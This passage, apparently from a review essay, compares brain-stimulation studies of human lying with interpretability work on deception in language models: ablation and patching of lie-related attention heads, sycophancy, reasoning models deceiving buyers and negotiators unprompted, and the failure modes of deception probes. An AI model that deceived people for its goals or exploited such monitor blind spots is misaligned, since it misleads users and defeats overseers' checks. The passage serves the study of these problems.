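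In *Does the inferior frontal sulcus play a functional role in deception?*, Verschuere, Schuhmann and Sack (2012) also looked in the inferior frontal cortex for the process that holds back the truth. They used a scan of each of their 26 participants to aim the coil at the right inferior frontal sulcus, a groove in this area. They then applied theta-burst stimulation, in which rapid bursts of pulses repeat five times a second. This can inhibit tissue for up to an hour. An earlier study had found that theta-burst stimulation of the same spot made people worse at stopping a movement.

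Participants were slower and made more errors when they lied, as usual, but real stimulation changed neither effect compared with a placebo coil. This counts against the idea that liars depend on this spot to hold back the truth. The result doesn't refute that idea, because the researchers didn't measure whether the pulses had inhibited the tissue, and the same pulses can have opposite effects in different people.

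### Changing how often people lie

*Non-invasive brain stimulation can induce paradoxical facilitation* describes a 2011 experiment in which Inga Karton and Talis Bachmann studied the inclination to lie. Participants saw a red or blue disc and could name its color truthfully or lie. They gave fewer truthful answers after slow pulses, which usually inhibit brain activity, over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) than after the same pulses over the parietal cortex. In a later experiment by the same group, excitatory pulses made people less truthful when applied over the right DLPFC but not the left.

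*Veracity enhancement using non-invasive brain stimulation* (Hou, Naseer and Brummett, 2025), a conference poster that reviews 22 papers, likewise reports that in TMS research people lied more after the right DLPFC was excited and less after it was inhibited. The pattern was not entirely stable even within Karton's group, since one of its 2014 papers reports that effects differed between the two hemispheres with excitatory pulses but not with inhibitory ones.

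Tang and colleagues, in *Stimulating the Right Temporoparietal Junction with tDCS Decreases Deception in Moral Hypocrisy* (2017), tested 92 people. In one of two conditions, about 23 of the 31 people with the anode over the right TPJ deceived (74%), compared with about 29 of 31 in the sham group (94%) and 29 of 30 with the cathode there (97%). In the other condition, about 24 people in the anode group deceived, only one more than in the first, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant. The size of people's lies also fell in the first condition only. The decrease might seem surprising if mentalizing helps people deceive, but a more excitable TPJ may have made people think more about the person they were cheating, as in the scans where TPJ activity accompanied concern for the receiver.

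### A current that reduced cheating

In the best-known study, *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation* (Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues, 2017), 145 participants rolled a die and reported the outcome. Each roll had a 50% chance of winning 9 Swiss francs, and participants could lie to earn more. Some received a current meant to excite the right DLPFC, while a control group received sham stimulation.

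As in the coin-flip studies, researchers could estimate cheating only from totals. If people win half of their rolls and falsely claim a win on a fraction c of the losing ones, the proportion of wins they report is

r = ½ + ½c, so c = 2r − 1

The control group reported winning 68% of the time and the stimulated group 58%, or about one fewer win for every ten rolls. *Can Brain Stimulation Make Someone More Honest?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2017) gives the corresponding cheating rates as 37% and 15%, which fit the formula apart from rounding. The arithmetic works only if these rates are shares of the losing rolls, although the article describes them as shares of all responses.

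The University of Zurich's *Brain stimulation influences honest behavior* reports that about 8% of participants cheated at every opportunity and that the current did not change how many did so. If these people made up 8% of both groups, everyone else cheated on about 32% of losing rolls without stimulation and 8% with it. The current seems to have reduced cheating among people who were torn between money and honesty.

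Maréchal and colleagues tested several other explanations and found that the current did not detectably change people's material self-interest, moral beliefs or mood. It also had no effect on financial choices that involved risk, ambiguity or waiting, so it did not simply make people more cautious or patient. The researchers conclude that it changed how people weighed honesty against money, rather than how much they valued either. That distinction is hard to draw, because giving honesty more weight in a decision looks very much like valuing it more. The study's questions about moral beliefs may have measured what people think is right, but not how much it matters to them when 9 francs are at stake.

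In a follow-up with 156 people, the current did not reduce cheating when another person received the money. This makes it hard to call the right DLPFC an honesty center, because cheating for someone else is also dishonest. Cohn says in PsyPost's *Non invasive brain stimulation can increase honest behavior* that the region is most likely not the only one responsible for honest behavior. The main result still counts against a lie center there, since exciting such a center should not make people lie less. It also fits the finding that patients with DLPFC damage lied more for money, although their damage was mostly on the left.

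*Does Gender Make a Difference in Deception?*, a later tDCS study of the DLPFC, only partly supports this account. Participants sent messages to a receiver, and stimulation affected how often they were honest overall. Maréchal and colleagues would expect the effect in rounds where honesty cost the sender money, but the study detected no difference in the effect between those rounds and the others. However, senders were already honest about 87% of the time in the other rounds, which left little room for honesty to increase.

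### Single pulses at five moments

Luber, Beynel and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Online Single Pulse Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, used TMS to test whether a region matters and when. They enrolled 15 people and analyzed data from 14. In a version of the playing-card test, each participant held six cards, falsely denied having three of them, admitted having the other three, and truthfully denied having any other card. To give participants a target to deceive, the researchers told them that a computer was using their answers to guess their hand, and all of them were surprised to learn afterward that it wasn't.

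On each trial, one pulse arrived 0, 80, 160, 240 or 480 milliseconds after the card appeared. The researchers targeted the left DLPFC, the right DLPFC and the midline of the parietal cortex on separate days. A pulse at 0 milliseconds served as the control, because it feels and sounds like the others but comes before the brain has processed the card.

Pulses over either side of the DLPFC had no detectable effect. Over the parietal midline, a pulse at 240 milliseconds slowed answers to an average of 1,080 milliseconds, compared with 980 for a pulse at 0. These averages combine all three types of card. The evidence specific to lies comes from a score that divides reaction time by the percentage of correct answers, so a higher score means worse performance. It rose from 0.011 with a pulse at 0 milliseconds to 0.013 with a pulse at 240. At 95% accuracy, lies would have taken very roughly a fifth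 of a second longer.

The evidence for the lie effect is weak. The overall test of whether the effect depended jointly on site, timing and card type was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Lies were also worse than truthful answers about cards participants did not hold, but not reliably worse than truthful answers about cards they did hold. As in the original card task, the difference may have come from recognizing a card in one's hand rather than from lying about it.

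In the paper's introduction, Luber and colleagues write, "There is no “deception region” of cortex, no “deception network.”" They reason that deception is a family of behaviors that share the aim of giving someone a false belief. People carry out each of these behaviors with general processes such as attention, working memory, weighing risks and mentalizing, so no single process is central to all of them.

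The study assumes, rather than shows, that no brain region is dedicated to lying. Testing three sites with one task could not show that no such region exists anywhere in the cortex. The variety of lies doesn't rule one out either, because very different behaviors can still share a step. Support for the premise comes instead from the pooled scans, which it fits well. Luber and colleagues call their results preliminary and say that they can't tell whether the pulse would have had the same effect without intent to deceive. They propose a control in which people withhold the usual answer for certain cards without lying.

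The paper also lists reasons why the DLPFC pulses might have failed. The task may have been too easy to need the DLPFC, the coil may have missed the right spot, the relevant processing may happen later than 480 milliseconds, or a single pulse may be too weak. The other hemisphere might also have compensated.

### Different functions or unreliable effects?

Side by side, the results look like this:

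| Study | Target and method | Task and sample | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priori and colleagues | DLPFC, current | Computerized lying task, 15 people | Slower lies |
| Mameli and colleagues | DLPFC, current | General and personal questions | Faster lies about general knowledge |
| Karim and colleagues | Anterior prefrontal cortex, inhibitory current | Mock theft, 44 people | Faster lies, less guilt |
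| Fecteau and colleagues | DLPFC, current | Questions about one's own life, 36 people | Smaller gap between lies and truths |
| Verschuere and colleagues | Right inferior frontal sulcus, pulses | Questions about the day, 26 people | None detected |
| Karton and Bachmann | DLPFC, pulses | Naming colors or objects, truthfully or not | More lies after inhibiting the left or exciting the right |
| Tang and colleagues | Right TPJ, excitatory current | Chosen deception, 92 people | Less deception in one of two conditions |
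| Maréchal and colleagues | Right DLPFC, excitatory current | Die rolls for money, 145 people | Less cheating |
| Luber and colleagues | DLPFC and parietal midline, single pulses | Playing cards, 14 people | None at the DLPFC; less efficient lies at the parietal midline |

Some of these findings only appear to conflict. A current could make a person quicker at lying on request and also less willing to lie for money, because the ability to lie is different from the inclination to do it. Inhibiting the front of the prefrontal cortex might reduce guilt, while exciting the DLPFC might give honesty more weight in the decision.

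Other conflicting results are harder to reconcile. Exciting the right DLPFC reduced lying in the die game but increased it when people named objects. Executive control may help people resist lying for money in the first task and override the automatic, truthful answer in the second. This explanation, which again draws on the moral-default idea, may be right. But nobody used that idea to predict these particular results, and the explanation could fit almost any outcome because it allows control to either increase or reduce lying.

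Small samples could produce the same inconsistent results. Researchers often express an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. With two groups of 12, as in Fecteau and colleagues' comparison of lies about films and shows, a difference is statistically significant only if d is at least about 0.85. If the true effect were 0.33, every significant result would exaggerate it more than twofold. If it were 0.1, about a quarter of the significant results would point in the wrong direction.

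In *Causal role of temporo-parietal junction for social behavior*, Soutschek and Mattes (2025) pooled 94 papers on TPJ stimulation and found an average effect of 0.33 across all kinds of social behavior. They also found 0.33 for deception, but with only five studies and 166 people, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 0.79. This result is better read as inconclusive, because the estimate is as large as the overall average but much less certain. Soutschek and Mattes instead take it as a sign that deception may not depend on the TPJ. Their deception category also combines telling lies with detecting other people's lies.

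Hou and colleagues report that excitatory current applied to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (DLPFC) increased truthfulness in four of six studies. This count gives small and large studies equal weight. Several papers in their review also used the guilty knowledge test, which reveals little about how honest people choose to be.

Research on anger and aggression gives reason for caution about prefrontal tDCS. In *A Meta‐Analysis of the Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation*, Denson, Choy and colleagues (2025) pooled 25 sham-controlled experiments and found an average effect of −0.03, practically zero. They also found no effect when they analyzed the DLPFC separately. These findings may not apply to lying, and Maréchal and colleagues had a far larger sample than most, so their result deserves more confidence than the others in the table. It still needs a direct replication.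 Ideally, researchers would give the same people the die game, a task with instructed lies and an equally difficult task without lies, and would use each person's own brain scan to place the stimulation.

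## Searches for lying circuits in language models

Several groups have looked for the parts of a language model, a program trained to predict text, that produce lies. They can test one part by switching it off, leaving the rest alone and asking the same question again. Stimulating a brain through the scalp is less precise, because researchers can't be sure which tissue they have changed.

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer adds to a list of numbers that the model keeps for every token. Within the layers, units called attention heads move information between positions, for example from the word "Australia" to the place where the answer will appear. A circuit is a set of parts that together produce a behavior. In ablation, researchers switch a head off, usually by setting its output to zero, and see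 which behavior disappears. In activation patching, they run the model twice, for example once with an instruction to lie and once with an instruction to be honest, and copy a head's activity from one run into the other. If the answer changes, the head affects the answer.

### Forty-six heads in Llama 2

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked Meta's LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true or false. To make wrong answers reflect lying rather than ignorance, they kept only statements that a smaller version of the model had judged correctly with more than 85% confidence. The large model was right more than 95% of the time with the best honest instructions and less than 5% of the time with the best lying instructions. Guessing would give 50%, so the model could only be wrong this consistently by using the right answer.

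The researchers then copied activity from honest runs into lying runs, five layers at a time. Patching layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy from 2% to 63%. To find out which attention heads mattered, they patched all the heads in those layers except one, leaving out a different head each time, and tested the model on 50 statements about science. Leaving out most heads made no difference, but leaving out any one of 46 lowered accuracy. Patching only those 46, or 0.9% of the heads in the model, raised accuracy on the full set of science statements to 83%.

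The same heads worked less well on other topics. Patching them brought accuracy to 72% for statements about companies and 69% for cities, but only 46% for chemical elements and 40% for inventions. The researchers also copied activity from lying runs into honest ones, and the model then got only about 20% of the science statements right.

All of these lies were told on instruction, and some barely count as lies. One of the "lying" prompts is only an instruction to output "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, as in a game where "yes" means "no". The prompt used to find the 46 heads does mention deceit, but it also includes an instruction to reply with the opposite of the correct answer. The test would therefore have picked out heads that reverse an answer on request. It might also have picked out heads that only carry the answer, because the patched activity came from runs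 in which the model was about to answer correctly.

Campbell and colleagues found some evidence that a lying model first works out the truth and then reverses it. They trained decoders, usually called probes in language model research, to tell true statements from false ones by the activity of a single attention head. In the earlier layers, many decoders trained on honest runs also worked on lying runs. After about layer 23, some were right only 10% of the time on lying runs, which means that the pattern for "true" had become the pattern for "false".

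### Twelve heads out of 1,024

To lie about the capital of Australia, a language model has to come up with another city, not just turn "true" into "false". Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, studied lies of this kind in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a technique that shows which word each layer would produce if the model stopped there. Candidate lies such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne" appeared before the model had written anything, while it was still processing the formatting markers between the question and the answer.

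Ablation suggested that information about the subject of the question reaches the markers around layer 10, and that information about the instruction to lie reaches them a layer or two later. Blocking either path disrupted the lies. Around layer 13, the combined information appears to pass to the position that produces the answer.

Huan and colleagues did not find this pattern when the model told the truth, and concluded that the model uses the markers specifically for lying. Their comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because the model only has to recall a fact to tell the truth, but has to combine a fact with an unusual instruction to lie. Asking it for an Australian city that is not the capital would be a fairer comparison, since it would still have to combine a fact with an instruction, but "Sydney" would be an honest answer.

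The researchers next searched the whole model for the attention heads whose removal reduced lying the most. They used questions that the model got wrong by mistake less than 10% of the time and lied about more than 90% of the time when told to. Setting 12 of the 1,024 heads to zero reduced wrong answers to about the level of honest mistakes. Setting 20 heads to zero also stopped the model from lying in a longer answer. When asked to make something up about Jeff Bezos, it had originally described a line cook from New Orleans, but with the heads off it described the founder of Amazon.

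This is a large effect from a small part of the network, and a brain region that behaved this way would be a serious candidate for a lie center. But the result would be the same if the words "tell a lie" stopped affecting the model's output for any reason. It would help to know whether the model could still write fiction, play a character or deliberately give a wrong quiz answer with the 12 heads turned off.

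Huan and colleagues report scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for a different intervention called steering. In steering, researchers leave all the heads on and add a fixed pattern to the model's activity, so these scores don't measure what removing the 12 heads would damage. Steering toward honesty raised honest answers from 20% to 60% when the model had been told to lie, but lowered its MMLU score from 61.3% to 59.7%. Huan and colleagues suggest that lying may share some machinery with creative or hypothetical thinking.

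### Turning left into right

If these heads reverse a known answer, they or similar ones should also contribute to honest tasks that require a reversal. *Representations in Motion* (Yang, Chan and colleagues, 2026) compared lying with such a task, mainly in the same model that Huan and colleagues used.

At each layer, they took the model's average activity for true statements and subtracted its average activity for false ones. The result is a direction, like the lists of weights in the brain decoder described earlier. They calculated it once for honest runs (u) and once for lying runs (v), and measured how closely the two agreed by their cosine:

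cosine = (u·v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the early layers, after true and false statements had separated, the two directions were nearly parallel. They began to diverge at about layer 9 and were almost opposite by the later layers. This agrees well with the reversal in Llama 2, and it occurred with most of the 156 ways of telling the model to lie.

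In the honest task, a prompt described where an object was from Alice's point of view, then asked where it was for somebody facing another way. The direction that separates "left" from "right" turned in much the same way. A similar turn occurred when the model followed an instruction to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. There was no clean turn when the model gave wrong answers out of ignorance, presumably because there was no known answer to transform.

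Yang and colleagues also patched attention heads. A handful in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect of the instruction to lie and also produced the turning, while randomly chosen heads did almost nothing. The researchers patched in average activity from many lying runs, which should carry the instruction more than the answer to any one statement. That makes it less likely that the heads matter only because they carry the answer.

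The researchers patched heads only in the lying task, so different heads could be turning left into right. The study does show that this reversal is not a signature of deception, though it would look like one to someone who had studied only lies.

### Agreeing with a user's mistake

Language models often agree with a user's false claims, which is called sycophancy. If the model has the right answer available, this is closer to an ordinary social lie than answering "False" on command is. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for attention heads involved in both sycophancy and lying in twelve models from five companies.

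For each task, Pandey ranked the heads by how much their output differed between two conditions, much like a contrast in a brain scan. For sycophancy, the conditions were whether the user's stated opinion was wrong or right. Pandey then counted the top heads that the two tasks shared. Two random lists of K heads from a model with N heads would share K² ÷ N heads on average. Gemma-2-2B has the fewest heads of the twelve models, 208, and its two lists of 15 shared 13 heads, while chance predicts about one. Across all twelve models, the tasks shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, with a median of 67%.

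However, in the "lying" part of this comparison, the model only reads true and false statements and tells no lies. Pandey acknowledges that the word refers only to a signal that separates true from false. A high overlap therefore means that the heads that respond to a false statement also respond to a user's false opinion, which is interesting but provides little evidence about lying.

In seven of the models, Pandey also tested instructed lies, which overlapped less with sycophancy. The overlap ranged from 25% to 74%, with a median of 36%. In Gemma-2-2B, instructed lies and sycophancy shared 6 of the top 15 heads, hardly more than the 5 that sycophancy shared with a control task involving no judgment of right and wrong. In larger models the overlap was many times what chance predicts, but some heads are active in almost any task. Pandey also traced the connections between heads in two models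 and found that these connections had very similar effects for sycophancy, false statements and instructed lies.

Switching off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy in judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. Removing a lie center should instead reduce lying. These heads seem to help the model resist a user's mistake, and in that respect they are more like the DLPFC in the patients who lied more after damage to it. The accuracy test is less informative for Qwen3-8B, which stayed at 50%. Guessing would give the same score on true-false statements, so the test could not show whether switching off the heads impaired the model's judgment.

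In the 70-billion-parameter models, switching off the shared heads no longer had a clear effect, although patching them did. Pandey attributes this to redundancy, with other parts of the model making up for the loss. When Meta retrained Llama-3.1-70B into Llama-3.3-70B, sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, but the number of shared heads fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Retraining evidently changed the model's tendency to agree without removing the components that detect the mistake.

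A part specific to lying could still exist among the heads that the tasks do not share, or at a later stage where the model overrides the signal that something is false. In Phi-4, 30 of the top 40 heads for instructed lying were not on the sycophancy list, but these heads may just process the instruction to lie.

### Deception without an instruction

In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied something closer to lies that models choose to tell. They put four models in five situations where deception was useful, but never told them to deceive. The models played a card game that involved false claims about face-down cards, guided someone through a maze while being paid per instruction, sold investments on commission, sold a used car with known defects, and negotiated a job offer. Each situation had a hidden true state, so a program could label most deceptions without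 anyone judging them.

All four were reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. Merrill and Srivastava wanted to know where in this text the model becomes likely to deceive. They cut the text off after a given sentence, had the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. If p(k) is the proportion after sentence k, the effect of that sentence is

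Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1)

Suppose a model writes 50 continuations of a text from the end of sentence 11, and 10 of them end with a false claim about a rival job offer. From the end of sentence 12, 35 of 50 do. The proportion rises from 20% to 70%, so Δ(12) is 0.5. The researchers called any Δ above 0.3 a commitment to deceive, since sampling error would rarely produce a jump that large. Only 16% to 58% of deceptive texts, depending on the model, contained one.

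To find the attention heads involved, they took a deceptive commitment sentence and an honest alternative from the same point, and copied activity from the honest sentence into the deceptive one. They ranked the heads using the card game and kept the smallest set that cut the probability of the deceptive sentence by at least half. The sets contained between 8 and 128 heads, or 0.8% to 8.3% of each model's total. Requiring a larger drop would have produced larger sets.

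In further card games, patching the selected heads reduced the probability of the deceptive sentence by 46% to 75%. In the other four situations, which were not used to select the heads, the probability fell by 31% to 77%. Patching random sets of the same size mostly reduced it by less than 15%, even when the heads came from the same layers, though the reduction reached about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B.

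Another control tested whether any change to the activity of the selected heads would have the same effect. The researchers patched in activity from unrelated deceptive sentences, which worked less well in every model than patching in activity from honest ones. They also added an average difference between deceptive and honest activity, taken from unrelated examples. This had little effect in most models, but in GPT-OSS-20B it reduced the probability by 51%, compared with 77% for the honest patch. The selected heads in that model seem sensitive to disturbance in general.

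The transfer from a card game to a car sale is the best evidence in these studies that different deceptions share a component, but it isn't clear that this component is about deception. In every situation the deceptive option also served the model's assigned interests, so the heads may encode a preference for winning or earning more. Lee and colleagues used a matched control game to expose this confound in a brain decoder, and nobody has run an equivalent control here. An honest patch also carries over the content of a different sentence, which would make the original sentence less likely whatever it was about. Choices between two honest sentences would test for this.

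Some of the labels are doubtful too. In the maze, any advice that did not follow a shortest route counted as deceptive, so a model that was merely bad at mazes would be labeled deceptive. Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge this, and also that the patching tests measured the probability of one sentence, which doesn't show how the model would have behaved afterward. When they steered one model as it wrote freely, deception fell from 63% to 52%. They did not combine the patching with tests of other abilities.

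### What deception decoders detect

Circuit studies try to change what a model says, but many other researchers have trained decoders just to detect its lies. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that one of their decoders caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found an error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the decoder caught 73% of deceptive answers.

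A bigger problem is that this kind of decoder learns to predict whether the model was told to be honest or dishonest, and its training data need not contain any lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the training. Researchers instruct the model to be honest or dishonest, then insert the same factual sentence as its reply in both cases. They use only the beginning of the sentence, such as "The blue whale is the", so that the decoder can't tell whether the statement will be true.

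*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that such decoders still separated the two instructions when the inserted reply stated nothing that could be true or false. Yang and colleagues also found that the signal followed the instruction. When their model was told to lie but failed to, its activity along the direction that separates honest from lying runs still looked like that of a successful lie.

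Other decoders respond to text that resembles deception. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two decoders from Goldowsky-Dill's group on replies that were false or sounded deceptive but were not meant to fool anyone. The model was being sarcastic, playing a game that allowed only wrong answers, speaking as a medieval peasant, or translating someone else's deceptive line. The decoders often flagged these replies as deception.

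von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for specific confounds. In one test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The researchers compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". A decoder that detects falsehood should prefer the first, while one that detects disobedience should prefer the second.

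They also had models answer as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A decoder could score well just by detecting the character's prompt, so in a harder version they placed both the true and the false answers after the same prompt. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B as AUC, the same measure used for the brain decoder, where 50% is chance.

| What the researchers trained the decoder on | Characters, different prompts | Characters, same prompt | Truth against obedience |
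|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 86% | 44% | 17% |
| Role-play with a reason to deceive | 94% | 82% | 39% |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 90% | 33% | 14% |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 91% | 90% | 3% |
| Simple facts, including wrong answers given on instruction | 98% | 98% | 100% |

All but one of the earlier decoders fell below chance on the last test, so they usually rated the wrong answer that followed the instructions as the more truthful one. The exception gave reversed results on several other tests. Von Klinski and colleagues trained their own decoder, in the bottom row, partly on examples where the instructions called for a false answer, so that it could not learn to detect obedience instead of truth.

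Their success shows that at least some of these confounds can be fixed. But the new decoder detects statements that disagree with the model's default answers. For safety reasons, Von Klinski and colleagues count all such statements as lies, even when the model is playing a character who believes them. Under the usual definition, a flat-earther who says that the Earth is flat is wrong but not lying. A decoder for falsehood is useful, but it can't locate an intention to deceive.

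Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on models that had learned to lie through training. One model acted on a belief that the user was a woman, for instance by using feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Its written reasoning showed that it was denying something it had just stated. They made 13 such models because they had found little evidence that most existing models trained to "lie" held a belief that contradicted what they said. Some of those existing models may only have learned to repeat a false sentence.

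Three detectors that used the model's activity or its word probabilities reached a balanced accuracy of 81% to 85% on lies that a prompt had called for. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 50%.) The detectors scored only 50%, 52% and 65% on lies the model had been trained to tell. When the researchers removed the training and put the original instructions back in the prompt, two of the detectors still did poorly on the lies about gender, so the kind of lie also contributed to the low scores.

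Another AI model that read the written reasoning did much better, scoring 82%. But Cooney and colleagues had chosen their examples by checking that the reasoning revealed the lie, which favored this method.

### Looking for something all lies share

A decoder trained on one kind of lie can fail on another even if the two have something in common inside the model, as Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) show in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained decoders on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. A decoder trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but all of them did little better than chance on sycophantic answers, with an AUC of around 55%.

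A single decoder trained on all these kinds of falsehood together worked on all of them, including sycophancy. There was therefore a common signal that the narrower decoders had missed, so a decoder's failure to transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate. However, the combined decoder could have succeeded by adding up several separate signals, in which case the common direction would be a product of the method.

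Steering experiments give some reason to doubt that the general direction plays a large causal role. Ying and colleagues found that pushing the model along directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident in correct answers, while pushing it along the general direction made its answers slightly worse. The sycophancy examples are also ambiguous. The user claims expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and the model changes its answer to match the user's, which may be flattery or may be deference to someone likely to be right.

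*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception with deception encouraged only by an incentive in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The cosine between the directions for the two kinds of deception was 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, while unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.01, so the two kinds overlap only in part. A decoder trained on uninstructed deception reached 98% balanced accuracy on instructed deception. Decoders trained on instructed deception reached at most 89% on uninstructed deception and could not reliably tell uninstructed fabrications from omissions.

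Steering with the instructed direction also worked on uninstructed deception. In a small set of examples, it made 97% of fabricated answers honest. Random directions of the same strength made 35% honest, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the model, regardless of direction.

Luikham found that steering worked best at a point where deception was barely detectable. Just before the model began its answer, a decoder for uninstructed deception scored 53%, with chance at 50%, yet directions taken from that point were the most effective for changing what the model said. Once the answer was under way, deception became easy to detect and steering became less effective. A decoder that works well may therefore be detecting a consequence of the deception, so researchers who want to find its cause have to intervene on the model.

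## How far the comparison between brains and language models carries

Researchers have found no lie center in the brain, and no set of attention heads in a language model that clearly serves deception and nothing else. The findings about brains give some support, though less than they seem to, to the idea that both results have the same explanation and that no network can lose its capacity to deceive without losing much else.

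### The argument from brains

Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. People lie by using general functions, such as memory, response inhibition, valuation and mentalizing.
2. Honest behavior depends on the same functions.
3. Lying involves nothing else.
4. Therefore, nobody can cut deception out of a network, whether a brain or a language model, without damaging its honest abilities.

Good evidence supports the claim that people lie by using general functions. Luber and colleagues start from this claim and cite a scheme that divides deception into managing information, risk, impressions and reputation, all of which people also manage in an honest job interview. Most regions on the pooled maps of lying also respond to tasks that involve memory or inhibition. This evidence comes mainly from instructed lies, so it is weaker for lies that people choose to tell.

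The safest claim is that honest behavior depends on the same functions as lying. An honest witness has to remember what happened, hold back guesses and consider what the jury already knows. Similarly, Yang and colleagues found that a change resembling a signature of lying also occurred in a language model when it honestly worked out left and right from someone else's point of view.

The claim that lying involves nothing else is the weakest, because it covers everything in the brain, while researchers have compared lying with only a few other tasks, using tools that would miss a small group of cells. Overlap with a memory task can't establish it either, because lying might still need something that the memory task doesn't. The most direct test goes slightly against the claim. After Lee and colleagues corrected their decoder for selfishness, it still distinguished lies from equally selfish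 choices slightly better than chance. The remaining signal may come from a general process, but nobody has shown that it does.

Even if all three premises were true, it wouldn't follow that preventing deception must harm other abilities. A simple program could store both a claim it represents as true and a claim it is meant to get the listener to believe. Honest communication also requires both, since a teacher wants students to believe something. The program deceives only when the two claims differ. No part of it is devoted to deception, so a search for a lie center would find nothing. Yet a programmer could add one rule that keeps the program silent whenever the claims differ, without harming its memory or its model of the listener. It is an open question whether a real network keeps these things separate enough for such a rule to work, and brain scans can't answer it for a language model.

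### What brains and models have in common

Any system that deceives reliably has to represent the truth, because a speaker who doesn't know the right answer will sometimes give it by accident. It also has to predict what the audience will believe, and it needs a goal that the false belief would serve. Brains and language models might therefore end up with similar parts, although evolution shaped brains and training on text shaped the models. This reasoning applies best to strategic deception, because denying that one has a playing card, or answering "False" on command, requires little more than knowing the truth and following a rule.

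People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth. Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models similarly write more reasoning before untruthful answers. They cite earlier work in which models wrote more reasoning for problems that took people longer to solve. They gave three models 210 multiple-choice questions and told them to play a truth-teller, a liar, or a "bullshitter" who answers without caring what is true.

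All three models wrote more reasoning as liars than as truth-tellers, much as people take longer to lie. But they also wrote more as bullshitters than as truth-tellers. Morales and colleagues had predicted the opposite, because someone indifferent to the truth doesn't have to hold it back. The extra reasoning may therefore come from working out how to follow an odd instruction. Each question also had one right answer and three wrong ones, so the liar had more options to choose from than the truth-teller.

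### Are the component abilities localized?

If a model deceives by using general abilities, it matters whether those abilities are in separate parts of the network. Neuroscientists find specialized brain areas with a localizer, a pair of tasks that differ mainly in the ability of interest. To find language areas, for example, they compare people's brain activity when reading sentences and when reading non-words.

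The language localizer works well on models. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes its use on 18 of them. Switching off the units it identified damaged performance on language tests far more than switching off random units did.

Mentalizing has been harder to locate in language models. The standard localizer, which Zheltyakova and colleagues used, contrasts outdated beliefs with outdated photographs. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied it to 11 language models and five models that also process images, and switched off the 1% of units that responded most strongly. This harmed performance on false-belief tests no more than switching off random units did. Switching off units identified by a localizer for difficult arithmetic harmed it more.

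A later study, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026), suggests why the localizer may have failed. The researchers looked for the attention heads that models use to solve false-belief problems. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves, and then Bob drives it to Juniper Lane. The model has to say where Alice would look for it. In a matching story, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model has to say where the picture shows it. A third task used Python code in which a copied list keeps its old values when the original changes.

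The same heads, in the middle to later layers, responded when a belief, a photograph or a copied list no longer matched the current state of things. To test whether these heads affected the answers, Sahin and colleagues measured the average change in their activity in one task and added it to their activity in another. A change from the photograph task shifted answers about beliefs slightly more than one from the belief task, and one from code had about 75% of the effect. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Changes from the belief task had 68% of the full effect on photographs and 36% on code.

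The human TPJ responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, so subtracting the photograph response from the belief response reveals it. If a model uses the same heads for both, the subtraction removes the activity researchers are looking for. Both studies included the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which makes this explanation more plausible. But Jamaa and colleagues measured the output of whole layers rather than individual heads, and Sahin and colleagues used only three story templates and can't rule out further heads that deal only with beliefs.

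Researchers have had more success with a wider range of material. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models with 1,400 items about beliefs, communication, moral intentions and economic games. Switching off the selective units they found made the models worse at mentalizing and at pragmatics, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. The models did not clearly get worse at grammar and simple inference, but they did get worse at keeping track of objects, which again points to a more general ability. Judging by the reported estimates, switching off the least selective units instead caused about three quarters as much loss in mentalizing.

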